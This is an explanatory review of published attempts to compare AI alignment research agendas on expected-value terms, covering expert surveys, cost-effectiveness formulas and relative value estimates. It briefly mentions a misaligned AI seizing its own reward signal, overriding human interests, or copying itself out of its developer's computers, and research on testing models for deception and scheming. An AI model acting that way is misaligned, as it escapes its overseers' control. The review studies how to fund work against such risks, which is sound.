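# Published attempts to compare alignment research agendas on common expected-value terms

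## What a common expected-value scale would have to contain

AI alignment is the problem of building AI that reliably pursues goals that are good for people, even if it is smarter than its builders. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system of this kind "aligned" and added that its builders should understand why they can trust it, since good behaviour in tests is not enough. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give three reasons for thinking the problem is hard. First, developers who set an AI to work on an open-ended task must specify what success means, and their specification tends to differ from what they intended. Second, even if the goal is specified correctly, a system can learn a different one in training, such as seizing control of its own reward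 signal. Third, the more intelligent party has a large advantage in a conflict of interests, so a misaligned AI well above human level could permanently override human interests. The worst outcomes are human extinction and a permanent loss of human control, either of which is usually called a "catastrophe".

Alignment research agendas involve very different kinds of work. Some researchers write mathematical proofs about software, while others want to make people smarter first. A funder with a fixed budget has to choose among them. The obvious way to choose, at least in principle, is to estimate how likely each agenda is to succeed, how much success would help, and what it would cost. Determining whether anyone has published such a comparison requires a standard for what counts as one.

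### Four families of bets

Formal methods are techniques for proving that a system meets a written specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose applying them to AI using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions change its surroundings, a safety specification states which changes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or bounds its probability of failure, provided the world model is right. Risk should fall because a proof can cover situations that no tester thought to try. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is backing this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

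Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical theory about agency, goals and decisions, and it produces definitions and theorems. Soares and Fallenstein note that before anyone could justify confidence in a practical chess program, Claude Shannon had to describe ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. They want an equivalent description for general intelligence, so that designers of a powerful AI know what problem it is solving and why they should expect it to succeed. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes a researcher's working day as reading mathematics books, pacing about, and trying to state and prove theorems, never yet wishing for an experiment. In a long reply to the post, a commenter objects that without experiments nobody can tell whether the mathematics describes any real AI or human, which in expected-value terms is a disagreement about the probability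 of success.

Human enhancement means raising human intelligence biologically so that people can solve alignment better. Proposed methods include editing the genes of embryos, selecting embryos over repeated rounds, editing adult brains and connecting brains to computers. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that smarter humans look like safer helpers than opaque machines because humans already share basic motives and can usually follow one another's reasoning. Smarter people might also write better treaties, or speed up science so much that nobody feels a need to rush towards superhuman AI. The Berkeley Genomics Project, which favours gene editing of embryos, says in its Manifund funding appeal, *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, that someone has to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning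 AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) until the smarter people are ready. Mother Jones (2026) reports that every developed country prohibits or tightly restricts embryo editing.

Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to reproduce the brain's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail, as well as producing correct outputs. Researchers would need to record a brain's activity, map its structure and then run the resulting model with some sort of body and environment. Foresight Institute, which organised the *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), hoped that faster progress could produce software minds with human values in time to lessen the danger from unaligned AGI. Zanichelli and colleagues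 estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

### Probability times impact, divided by cost

The expected value of a bet is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose a research bet has only two outcomes: it succeeds and cuts the probability of catastrophe by some amount, or it fails and changes nothing. The sum then shrinks to a single product:

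expected value = probability of success × reduction in catastrophe risk given success

Dividing by the cost gives a return per pound. The figures in this table are invented, and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Invented bet | Cost | Chance of success | Cut in risk given success | Expected value | Return per £1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | £50m | 5% | 4 percentage points | 0.2 points | 0.004 points |
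| Whole brain emulation | £500m | 0.5% | 30 percentage points | 0.15 points | 0.0003 points |

The formal-methods and emulation bets have similar total expected value. Per pound, the formal-methods bet has about thirteen times the expected value of the emulation bet, which would need a success chance of nearly 7% to match it. Somebody with £500m to spend and no other options might still fund emulation, so it matters whether a comparison reports total value or value per pound.

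The invented emulation bet looks underpriced against real cost estimates. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping the wiring of one mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the automated tracing. At those prices, £500m would cover the imaging of one mouse brain but not the correction. A 0.5% chance of a useful human emulation would therefore depend on funding from others or a steep fall in costs, and the estimate would have to include the chance of either happening.

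A worked estimate for emulation does exist. The LessWrong user djbinder (2026), in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, priced a $100 million investment made before AGI arrives. The post's argument is that emulations will probably come after AGI and be far worse value than AI for nearly any task, so they could matter only if governments agreed to a global halt in AI development and the halt held long enough. The sum has four steps:

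- The money brings emulation forward by about 0.3 months.
- That raises the chance of having emulations before the halt collapses by about 0.3 percentage points. (If emulation takes 12 months to build and the halt is equally likely to fail in any month, the gain is at most 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or 0.9 points; djbinder marks this down because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.)
- There is a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle and, given that, a 10% chance that politics allows a halt, which makes 1% for both.
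- In that world, having emulations in time cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 points.

The product is 0.0003 points for the whole $100 million. Per million dollars, that is roughly a hundredth of the return in the invented example. djbinder calls the framework very stylized, and the two 10% figures are plainly guesses. Raising each to 30% would multiply the product by nine. Still, readers can see which figures they disagree with, which they couldn't do with a bare verdict on emulation.

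Because these numbers are so small, writers on the subject use smaller units. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and a "microdoom", the unit in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The invented formal-methods bet is worth 20 basis points, or 2,000 microdooms. Dividing cost by risk reduction gives a price per basis point of £2.5m for the formal-methods bet, £33m for the emulation bet, and about $3.3 billion on djbinder's figures. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere 2026), which was written some years before its publication, gives two benchmarks for these prices. It argues that funders should readily accept anything near $5.4 million per basis point, the price they would pay if they spent all their money and removed all existential risk. It puts the most that even an effort employing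 tens of millions of people could sensibly pay at around $3 billion per basis point. Both benchmarks have wide ranges (the upper one runs from $400 million to $23 billion), so they can only separate very good opportunities from hopeless ones.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) addresses how much society should spend on AI risk in total, but not how to divide the money between agendas. It finds that in most of the scenarios modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. The total depends on how effective the spending is.

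The two-outcome formula also leaves out harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers cannot produce a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, which would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. If the invented emulation bet has a 5% chance of yielding only partial results that raise the risk by 3 points, the expected loss is 0.15 points, which reduces the bet's expected value to zero.

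### What would have happened anyway

A bet deserves credit only for its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that another funder would have paid for the same formal-methods work. The first funder's £50m then buys 40% of the 0.2 points, or 0.08, setting aside any good the second funder does with the money it saves. If the chance of another funder for the emulation bet is only 10%, that bet is credited with 0.135 points. Formal methods still yield more per pound, now by about six to one, but emulation now yields more in total. Soares and Fallenstein reasoned similarly in 2014. They thought program verification was crucial but left it out of their agenda because a lively community was already working on it.

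Marginal impact is what the next pound adds, given everything already spent. It is usually lower than the average, because the best people and projects tend to get funded first. In djbinder's estimates, a $10 million investment brings emulation forward by 0.15 months, $100 million by 0.3 months and $1 billion by half a month. The average return on the full billion is 0.05 basis points, but after the first $100 million, the remaining $900 million returns only about 0.02 basis points per billion. The same applies to adding people. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* includes a model in which one additional career averts 49 microdooms, and warns that this figure is very sensitive to how many people already work in the field. Comparing an average return for agent foundations with a marginal return for formal methods would therefore be misleading, even if both figures were correct.

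### Four tests for a published comparison

A common scale means one success event and one unit of impact, applied to every agenda in the comparison. Four questions check for it.

1. Does it name one success event? The success event is the stated outcome whose probability somebody is estimating. For formal methods it could be that a verifier works, or that a working verifier lowers the risk of catastrophe, and these are far apart: Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that a technical solution is not sufficient unless the world adopts it. The 5% in the invented example might be a 25% chance that the verifier works times a 20% chance that leading developers use it. Setting the 25% beside emulation's 0.5% would flatter formal methods fivefold.

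2. Does it give probabilities? Two people can agree that emulation is a long shot when one means 1 in 20 and the other 1 in 2,000, and the expected values they imply then differ by a factor of a hundred. A ranking or a word such as "promising" cannot go into the formula.

3. Does it use one unit of impact? Scores on a checklist will not do, because, as NunoSempere points out, a project that scores twice as high is not thereby twice as valuable. The difficulty applies to a 2025 survey in which experts rated research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Percentage points of catastrophe risk are a better unit, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the microdooms post gives a practical reason: people who disagree wildly about how many humans will ever live can still agree on what a microdoom is. The starting level of risk has to be the same throughout, though.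 Nobody who puts the total risk at 10% can accept a bet that cuts it by 30 points.

4. Does it cover all four families? The hard choice for a funder is between work on AI systems and work on human brains, and a comparison confined to one side cannot inform it. djbinder's estimate has a stated event, probabilities and a unit, but it covers only emulation, with no figure for formal methods, agent foundations or human enhancement.

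## Expert ratings of research areas by importance and tractability

djbinder's estimate for brain emulation works through a single bet in detail. Expert ratings do the reverse: they cover dozens of research areas and give each one only two or three scores. The case for them is practical. A funder who refuses to compare formal verification with, say, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside an AI model) will still end up paying for one and not the other, perhaps because a friend works on it. If fifty specialists answer the same written questions, anyone can read the questions, check the scores and argue with both. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, add that funders without such a guide may simply follow the most visible labs, at the expense of less publicised work that would do more good. Ratings also ask little of the respondents. Researchers who would never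 put a probability on solving alignment may well be willing to tick a box from 1 to 5.

### Two earlier scorecards

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) scores ten existing fields of AI research out of ten for how much new contributions would help to stop AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. It also scores each field's educational value and neglect. Critch, an AI safety researcher, called the scores entirely subjective. Interpretability and accountability scored highest for helpfulness, at 8 each. He was worried mainly about a world in which many institutions run many AI systems, and thought researchers could help most by showing early that the rules a society might want for AI are technically possible to meet.

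Agent foundations ranked seventh of the ten areas for helpfulness, with a score of 3, but first for educational value, with an 8. Critch argued that if AI systems perform some operation a million times, being even 55% sure that none ends in disaster requires being about 99.99994% sure of each, which calls for a very good understanding of how agents make decisions. But the same understanding could help somebody build a powerful decision-making system that is hostile to people, so he expected the work to be reliably useful only when researchers aimed it at real ethical problems.

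The lowest mark, 1 out of 10, went to preference learning and to robustness research, which tries to keep AI systems reliable in conditions unlike those they were trained in. In the comments, one reader asked whether Critch had based the robustness mark on the assumption that companies release a product as soon as it is reliable enough. If they do, better research only brings the release forward without making the product safer. Critch replied that this was more or less his assumption. The reader found it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, in which case the research makes released products more reliable and deserves a higher mark. The reader also suspected that most of the post's unusual opinions came from unusual numerical estimates of the risks, and wanted an argument about how large those risks were, which the marks don't provide.

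Hendrycks and Woodside (2022), in a post from their series on pragmatic AI safety, rated twelve research areas from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability. The short reasons beside the ratings and the criticisms listed under each area are more informative than the dots. Transparency, for instance, has three dots for importance and one each for neglectedness and tractability, and its listed criticisms include the complaint that tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US defence research agency, had produced nothing solid. The dots do little to separate the areas, since nine of the twelve have three for importance and none has only one. Hendrycks and Woodside also limited the list to problems that researchers can study through machine-learning experiments without making AI more capable, which excludes human enhancement, brain emulation and nearly all of agent foundations.

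### The 2025 survey

O'Brien and his co-authors, several of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted a ranking that didn't depend on one or two people. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 20 categories and 105 narrower areas, starting from a 2024 review of open problems with large language models and revising the list after talking to about 15 experts. They then invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers used as examples of the areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them responded, or about one in ten. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas they knew well, producing 546 assessments, an average of about five per area.

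For each area, respondents said how strongly they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** if researchers resolved "the core challenges of this sub-area" and somebody put the solutions into practice, this "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives, or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
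- **Tractability:** "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" will bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

The promise score is the mean importance rating times the mean tractability rating, so it can range from 1 to 25. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, and ranked the other 76. The table shows the top four areas, the bottom one, and the four related to formal methods and agent foundations.

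| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting the abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for whether a model deceives, schemes, persuades or understands its own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
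| 4 | Tools for overseeing AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 11.84 |
| 54 | Formal verification | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 |
| 76 | Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

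The entry on verifiable architectures includes the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, whose paper O'Brien and colleagues cite as an example. Embedded agency and decision theory make up much of agent foundations. Embedded agency is the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts prefer practical evaluation to theory, because nine of the top fifteen areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. The tractability question probably explains part of this preference. A team can build a good test for dangerous biological knowledge in two years with $10 million, and its success is easy to see. Work on a theory of embedded agency is much less likely to produce measurable progress in that time.

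However, the middling theory scores came from people who had chosen that category as a match for their expertise. Formal verification, decision theory, embedded agency and verifiable architectures all belong to one category, along with two other areas. Each of the six drew between 10 and 12 ratings, so roughly the same dozen people must have rated all of them. Comparisons within the category are therefore safer than comparisons across the table, where a person who rated tests for biological dangers may never have seen the question on decision theory.

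Ratings also depend on how the list divides a field. Interpretability appears as several entries. One, on checking and applying interpretability methods, ranks 13th with a score of 17.50, while another, on analysing a model's features and circuits, ranks 60th with 10.86. If the survey had treated interpretability as a single area, as Critch did, the field's score would have fallen somewhere in between and hidden this difference.

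Readers can catch mistakes because O'Brien and colleagues published their full results. They write that an area needed a mean rating of at least 4 for both importance and tractability to enter their top fifteen, but two of the fifteen have mean tractability ratings of 3.86 and 3.50.

### Emulation and enhancement

Whole brain emulation was one of the 105 areas, in a category for AI systems other than language models. All four areas in that category got too few ratings, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped them. Respondents saw a description of emulation research that covered copying a brain accurately and keeping the copy safe and ethical. It didn't mention that emulations might help people align other AI systems, which was Foresight Institute's reason for speeding up their development. A respondent could therefore have rated emulation as a hazard to manage without considering whether it could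 help with alignment.

Human enhancement isn't on the list. The closest entries concern better ways of eliciting people's preferences and better teamwork between people and AI, and neither involves raising anyone's intelligence. Human enhancement is missing because O'Brien and colleagues prioritized work on an AI model or its immediate environment, including hardware and monitoring tools, and embryo editing is outside that scope. The survey therefore provides some evidence on only two of the four families of bets.

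### Why the promise score is not an expected value

Multiplying importance by tractability can give an expected value if the units are right. Suppose that solving an area completely would cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, and that $10 million would buy a twentieth of the solution. If every part of the solution helps equally, the return is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2 points per $10 million. The survey's two questions roughly correspond to these two quantities, but an agreement rating doesn't give a value for either.

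Agreement ratings measure how sure a respondent is that a reduction in risk would be significant, but "significant" can mean very different amounts. One respondent might be certain that an area would cut the risk by 2 points and another that a different area would cut it by 20, and both would tick 5. The scale is also too narrow. An area that every rater gave the lowest rating on both questions would still score 1, a twenty-fifth of the maximum, and the highest published score is less than five times the lowest. By comparison, NunoSempere's two benchmarks for the cost of risk reduction differ by a factor of more than 500.

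The two questions also refer to different events. For importance, respondents imagine that researchers have solved the whole problem and that people are using the solution. For tractability, they imagine measurable progress after two years. Neither rating measures how likely the full solution is, so a programme on verified architectures could earn a 5 on both questions even if it made measurable progress every two years for decades and never finished.

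The threshold for severe harm also covers harms of very different sizes, from an AI-assisted cyberattack that costs $11 billion to human extinction. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately set it low so that experts from many backgrounds could accept it. As a result, an area that prevents expensive accidents can score as well as one that prevents human extinction, but much of the argument for formal methods and agent foundations rests on preventing extinction.

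The score also can't represent research that backfires, because a respondent who expects harm can only withhold agreement on the scale from 1 to 5. One respondent worried that research on emerging abilities, the top-ranked area, would also help developers make AI more capable, which might cancel the benefit to safety.

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for each of 24 AI risks, even if companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. Calculating the expected value of research areas from these figures would also require estimates of how much each area reduces each risk.

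### The error on one score

Of all the ranked areas, the experts disagreed most about verifiable architectures. The variance, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their mean, was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. The variances for oversight of AI agents were 0.50 and 0.44.

Because twelve people gave whole-number ratings, the published means and variances nearly determine the individual answers. Only one set of tractability ratings fits: five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. Two sets fit for importance: either seven 5s, two 4s, one 2 and two 1s, or eight 5s, three 2s and one 1. Although the mean importance was 3.92, at most two people answered 4. Most thought the area extremely important, and three or four thought it was not important. A funder who expects the people who answered 5 to be right even half the time might reasonably prefer this area to one that everybody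 rates 4.

The variances also show how far the score might move with a different dozen experts. The standard error of a mean is the square root of the variance divided by the number of raters, which gives √(2.63/12) = 0.47 for importance and √(2.97/12) = 0.50 for tractability. If the two errors are independent, the error on the product is approximately

√[(3.33 × 0.47)² + (3.92 × 0.50)²] ≈ 2.5

The promise score is therefore about 13.1 ± 2.5, or 10.6 to 15.6. Areas with scores in that range hold ranks 24 to 61, half of the 76 places, and include decision theory, formal verification and embedded agency. A range of two standard errors in each direction, the usual rough convention for 95% confidence, would cover ranks 10 to 71.

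The true error is probably larger. People who find an area important may also tend to find it tractable, and if the errors in the two ratings were perfectly correlated, the error on the score would be 3.5. The calculation also treats the twelve respondents as a random sample of experts, but nine out of ten invited researchers never answered.

The top of the table is also sensitive to individual ratings. All three people who rated the importance of research on emerging abilities gave it a 5, but at least one other person rated its tractability and not its importance. If that person had given a 3 for importance, the area would have dropped from first place to a tie for fourth, and a 1 would have dropped it to a tie for 14th.

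O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, and one of their caveats bears directly on the theory scores. The budget and deadline in the tractability question may have disadvantaged long-term approaches, especially those that need more than $10 million. They accepted this because they wanted to guide the next few million dollars rather than "grand-challenge" bets. As a partial remedy, they separately list areas that scored high on importance and low on tractability, and suggest larger programmes for them. One example is access control for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which scored 4.75 on importance and 2.75 on tractability. The theory areas don't qualify for this list because their mean importance is below 4.

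The second caveat is that experts may favour their own fields. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether they did. O'Brien and colleagues asked everyone to rate areas within their expertise, hoping to make the bias uniform, but this keeps the ranking fair only if specialists in every field overrate their own work by the same amount. They propose asking future respondents which areas they work in. They would also like to run a survey continuously, because new kinds of model had already raised new problems by the time this survey was published.

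### Adding effort and crowding

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, came closer to a return on investment. The paper is a joint project of Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, the research organisation RAND and several others. Five interviews produced a first list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met for a workshop, seven of them from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas, the organisers merged duplicates, and the participants rated the projects for importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts scored the effort that each project would take. Finally, two researchers searched public sources for groups already doing the work. For each of the 68 projects on the final list, the formula was

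cost-effectiveness = mean importance ÷ [mean effort × (existing efforts + 1)]

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If two groups are already at work, a new one gets a third of the credit. This is a crude estimate of counterfactual impact that treats a large government programme and a small company as equal contributors. "Effort" includes organisational difficulty as well as money, so the result isn't a return per dollar.

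Gekker and colleagues also converted importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide. A 5 now counts ten times as much as a 4, and a project can have a negative value, which the promise score doesn't allow.

Formal methods ranked much lower under the new formula. A project to prove that an unaligned AI cannot take particular actions, such as copying itself out of its developer's computers, came tenth for importance with 35.20, but its cost-effectiveness was 0.03. The most cost-effective project, an online hub for security guidance, scored 2.29 despite an importance of only 8.75. Since the hub has a quarter of the proof project's importance and about 75 times its cost-effectiveness, the proof project's effort multiplied by its crowding must be roughly 300 times the hub's. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026)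 notes that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

Some of the workshop's results agree with the 2025 survey. Confidential computing, which protects a model's weights in special hardware while the model runs, ranked fourth for importance at the workshop but had a cost-effectiveness of only 0.02. O'Brien's respondents rated it 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. Two separate panels answering different questions both found the work valuable and difficult, which is better evidence than either panel's ratings alone.

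The workshop panel was small, though, and the stretched scale magnifies the effect of each rating. If one of fourteen raters changed a 4 to a 5, the project's mean would rise by 90 ÷ 14, or 6.4 points. That change would move the proof project from tenth place to fifth. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the scale may amplify extreme ratings and that inviting people through professional networks may have biased the sample. They also disclose that Irregular sells some of the services the paper recommends, including security assessments and red-teaming (simulated attacks on a system), and that its researchers helped design the method. RAND had independent reviewers check whether this had skewed the results.

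All 18 of the paper's final priority areas concern security. They do not include agent foundations, human enhancement or brain emulation, so the exercise leaves out more of the four families than the 2025 survey did.

A ranking can also depend on how widely the points on the rating scale are spaced. In the 2025 survey, work on evaluation methods has a higher mean importance than verifiable architectures, 4.14 against 3.92. The published figures imply that the fourteen people who rated evaluation methods gave four 5s, eight 4s and two 3s. With the workshop's spacing, those ratings average 34. The published figures for verifiable architectures fit two possible sets of ratings, which average 58 and 66 with the same spacing, so the order reverses in either case. The workshop participants had a scoring guide to justify the wide spacing, but O'Brien's respondents had only degrees of agreement,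 and nobody asked them how many times better a 5 was than a 4.

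## Estimates of research value as ratios and probabilities

In relative value estimation, a researcher directly estimates how many times better one piece of research is than another, which a rating doesn't show. For example, the researcher might judge that project A is worth ten times as much as project B or, more cautiously, between three and thirty times as much.

The main argument for estimating research value as ratios and probabilities is that people can check and revise the estimates with arithmetic. If someone says A is worth ten Bs, B is worth four Cs, and A is worth five Cs, at least one of those estimates is wrong, because the first two imply that A is worth forty Cs. Similarly, evidence that halves the probability of a working verifier also halves the probability that developers end up using one. Nobody can check or revise a rating of 4 out of 5 this way, because the rater never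 committed to a quantity.

### How ratios become a scale

In 2022 Nuño Sempere, in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, tried the method on finished research. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.) Sempere, who also proposed the two benchmarks for the price of a basis point, was then at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small non-profit that built estimation software. Six researchers spent one to two hours each valuing 15 works, which ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The procedure had five steps:

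1. An app shows the researcher two works and asks how many times as valuable one is as the other. The answer can be 10, or 0.01.
2. The app chooses the next pair by merge sort, which orders a long list by merging shorter ordered ones. Fifteen works need at most about 45 of the 105 possible comparisons, and nobody can end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.
3. One work serves as the reference and gets a value of 1. Sempere used a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it.
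4. For every other work, Sempere multiplied the ratios along each chain of comparisons that led steadily up or down to the reference.
5. The work's value is the geometric mean of the results. For n results, this is the nth root of their product.

Suppose one chain of comparisons gives a work a value of 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 times the reference, another gives 5 × 4 = 20 times, and a direct comparison gives 25 times. The geometric mean is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31.

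An ordinary average would give contradictory answers. If A is worth ten Bs by one chain of comparisons and a tenth of a B by another, then on average A is worth about five Bs, but B is also worth about five As. The geometric mean makes them equal. But it works only for positive numbers, which is a problem because some people think that certain agendas do harm and so have negative value.

The six researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed about the ratios. The ratio between the most and least valuable works was about 130,000 for one researcher and about four trillion for another. Researchers' own answers were also inconsistent. Misha Yagudin's chain of comparisons made one work 400 times as valuable as another, but Yagudin's direct comparison gave 33. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent and mostly was, but two ways of deriving the ratio between the same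 pair of works from Leech's answers still gave 10 and 50,000.

Errors grow with the length of a chain of comparisons. If each comparison is typically off by a factor of two in a random direction, a chain of four will typically be off by a factor of four. Averaging several chains removes some of this noise, and a funder could also pull extreme estimates back towards the average. Neither method helps if the researchers have no settled view of the values. Sempere had hoped to use the group's combined estimates as a standard for judging new projects, but gave up that idea after seeing the results.

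Participants answered under their own names, so readers can also check for favouritism, which they can't do with the anonymous 2025 expert survey. The evidence is slight and mixed. Linch Zhang valued one of his own posts more highly than the others did, but his estimate for another was at the low end of the group.

### Nine grants, valued twice

Later that year, Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* applied the method to real funding decisions. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, made nine grants above $10,000 to reduce AI risk in 2018. They included $429,770 for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford, $1,145,000 for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, and $100,000 for machine-learning security at Stanford. Another $150,000 went to a retraining programme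 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of the research on agent foundations began. None of the nine grants funded brain emulation or human enhancement.

Six people took part, four of them from the earlier experiment. They estimated each grant's counterfactual value as it looked in 2022, so a good project that would have found another funder could score low. This time the participants could give ranges, and "1 to 10" meant they were 90% confident that the true ratio lay between 1 and 10.

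Participants used two methods. The first was pairwise comparison in the app. The second was a tree, in which they compared each grant with a reference grant in the same category, then compared the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. The top of the tree was a percentage reduction in existential risk, and one participant credited a year of Christiano's work with a 0.03% reduction.

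That top level could turn a list of ratios into expected values. If 0.03% means 0.03 percentage points, a year of Christiano's work is worth 3 basis points. djbinder's estimate for a $100 million investment in brain emulation was 0.03 basis points, a hundredth as much. But if the participant meant 0.03% of the existing risk, and that risk is 10%, the year is worth 0.3 basis points, only ten times djbinder's estimate. The two figures also come from different people, who may disagree about how dangerous AI is, and neither person made this comparison between agendas.

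Five participants valued all nine grants by both methods, which produced 45 pairs of ranges. In 19 pairs, the same person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. This happened on one grant for the most consistent participant and on six for the least consistent. Four of the five participants gave ranges that did not overlap for the Stanford grant.

Two ranges that don't overlap cannot both contain the true value, so at least 19 of the 90 ranges must have missed it. That is 21%, whereas 90% ranges should miss only 10% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since both ranges in a pair can miss even when they overlap. A few participants sometimes gave 80% ranges, which would account for some of the misses. Sempere thought the ranges were generally too narrow and attributed some of this to the instructions, which didn't make clear whether to estimate a grant's actual value or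 its expected value.

After seeing their two sets of answers, participants gave a best guess, scaled so that the nine grants added up to 100. Many put most of the value on a single grant. One gave the Oxford grant 71 and the next best, a scholarship for two students, 21.2. The other seven grants, which cost $3.56 million in total, shared the remaining 7.8. By this participant's figures, the Oxford grant did about 75 times as much good per dollar as those seven combined.

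### Agreement after a discussion

About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour and then estimated their value again. The new ranges mostly agreed. For the first grant in the table, the widest range ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and the narrowest from 48 to 90. Another participant's range ran from −16 to 54, with the negative values allowing for the possibility that the grant had done harm. All six ranges include the values from 48 to 54.

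Overlap is a lenient test, however, because a range as wide as 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost any other estimate. The person who gave that range and the person who gave 48 to 90 may still have disagreed about what the grant was worth. If both ranges describe lognormal distributions (bell curves on a scale where each step multiplies the value), the wide one has a median of 10 and a mean of about 500, because a small chance of a huge value pulls the mean up. The narrow one has a median of 66 and a mean of 67. The narrow range therefore implies a value over six times as high as the wide one if we compare medians, but about a seventh as high if we compare means.

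Expected value is a mean, so summarising wide ranges by their medians undervalues long shots. In the published results, participants accidentally gave means before the discussion and medians afterwards, so a reader cannot tell how much of the change between the two tables came from the discussion.

Sempere treats the agreement as weak evidence of accuracy, because social pressure could also have produced it. Another source of agreement was the briefing everyone received at the start, which included some of Sempere's own opinions about the grants. Some participants found these opinions useful, while others said they paid them little attention. Sempere proposed a better test, in which an independent group would estimate the same grants.

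The participants also had an easier task than a funder choosing between agendas, because they were judging finished work and had four years of results to look at. They still often contradicted themselves. A funder might have to estimate the value of a future brain emulation, which depends on scientific results and political decisions that nobody has seen.

Sempere, crediting Ozzie Gooen with the idea, offers one reason to prefer ratios. If a funder decides that the future is larger than it thought, the absolute value of every project rises but the ratios stay the same. This holds only if the change raises every project's value by the same factor. For example, coming to believe that governments will halt AI development greatly raises the value of brain emulation, which needs the extra time, but may hardly affect the value of a safety test for next year's models.

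The exercise took little time. Sempere estimated 20 to 40 hours in total, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, and thought that one or two people working full time could cover the 300 to 1,000 grants that funders in effective altruism make each year. There are far fewer research agendas, so even ten times as many hours on each would be feasible. But QURI, the institute behind both experiments, has stopped doing new research. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, its founder mentions a small team, a tight computing budget and a job offer from Google DeepMind that seemed to have higher expected value. The founder adds in the comments that raising money was difficult even though QURI mostly asked for much less than $1 million a year, and that two funds interested in this kind of work had closed fairly quickly.

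### Estimates with every step written out

For important decisions, Sempere recommends writing down the steps by which a project might reduce risk and putting a probability on each, which is slower than using ratios. The example is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Oxford group that received the 2018 grant. Sempere supposes a 12% chance of AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that such an AGI is built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it if it is built there. If all three happen, Sempere supposes that GovAI's work raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%, partly because Allan Dafoe of GovAI had taken a senior strategy job at DeepMind.

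The published answer is 8.1 basis points, but the steps don't produce it. They give

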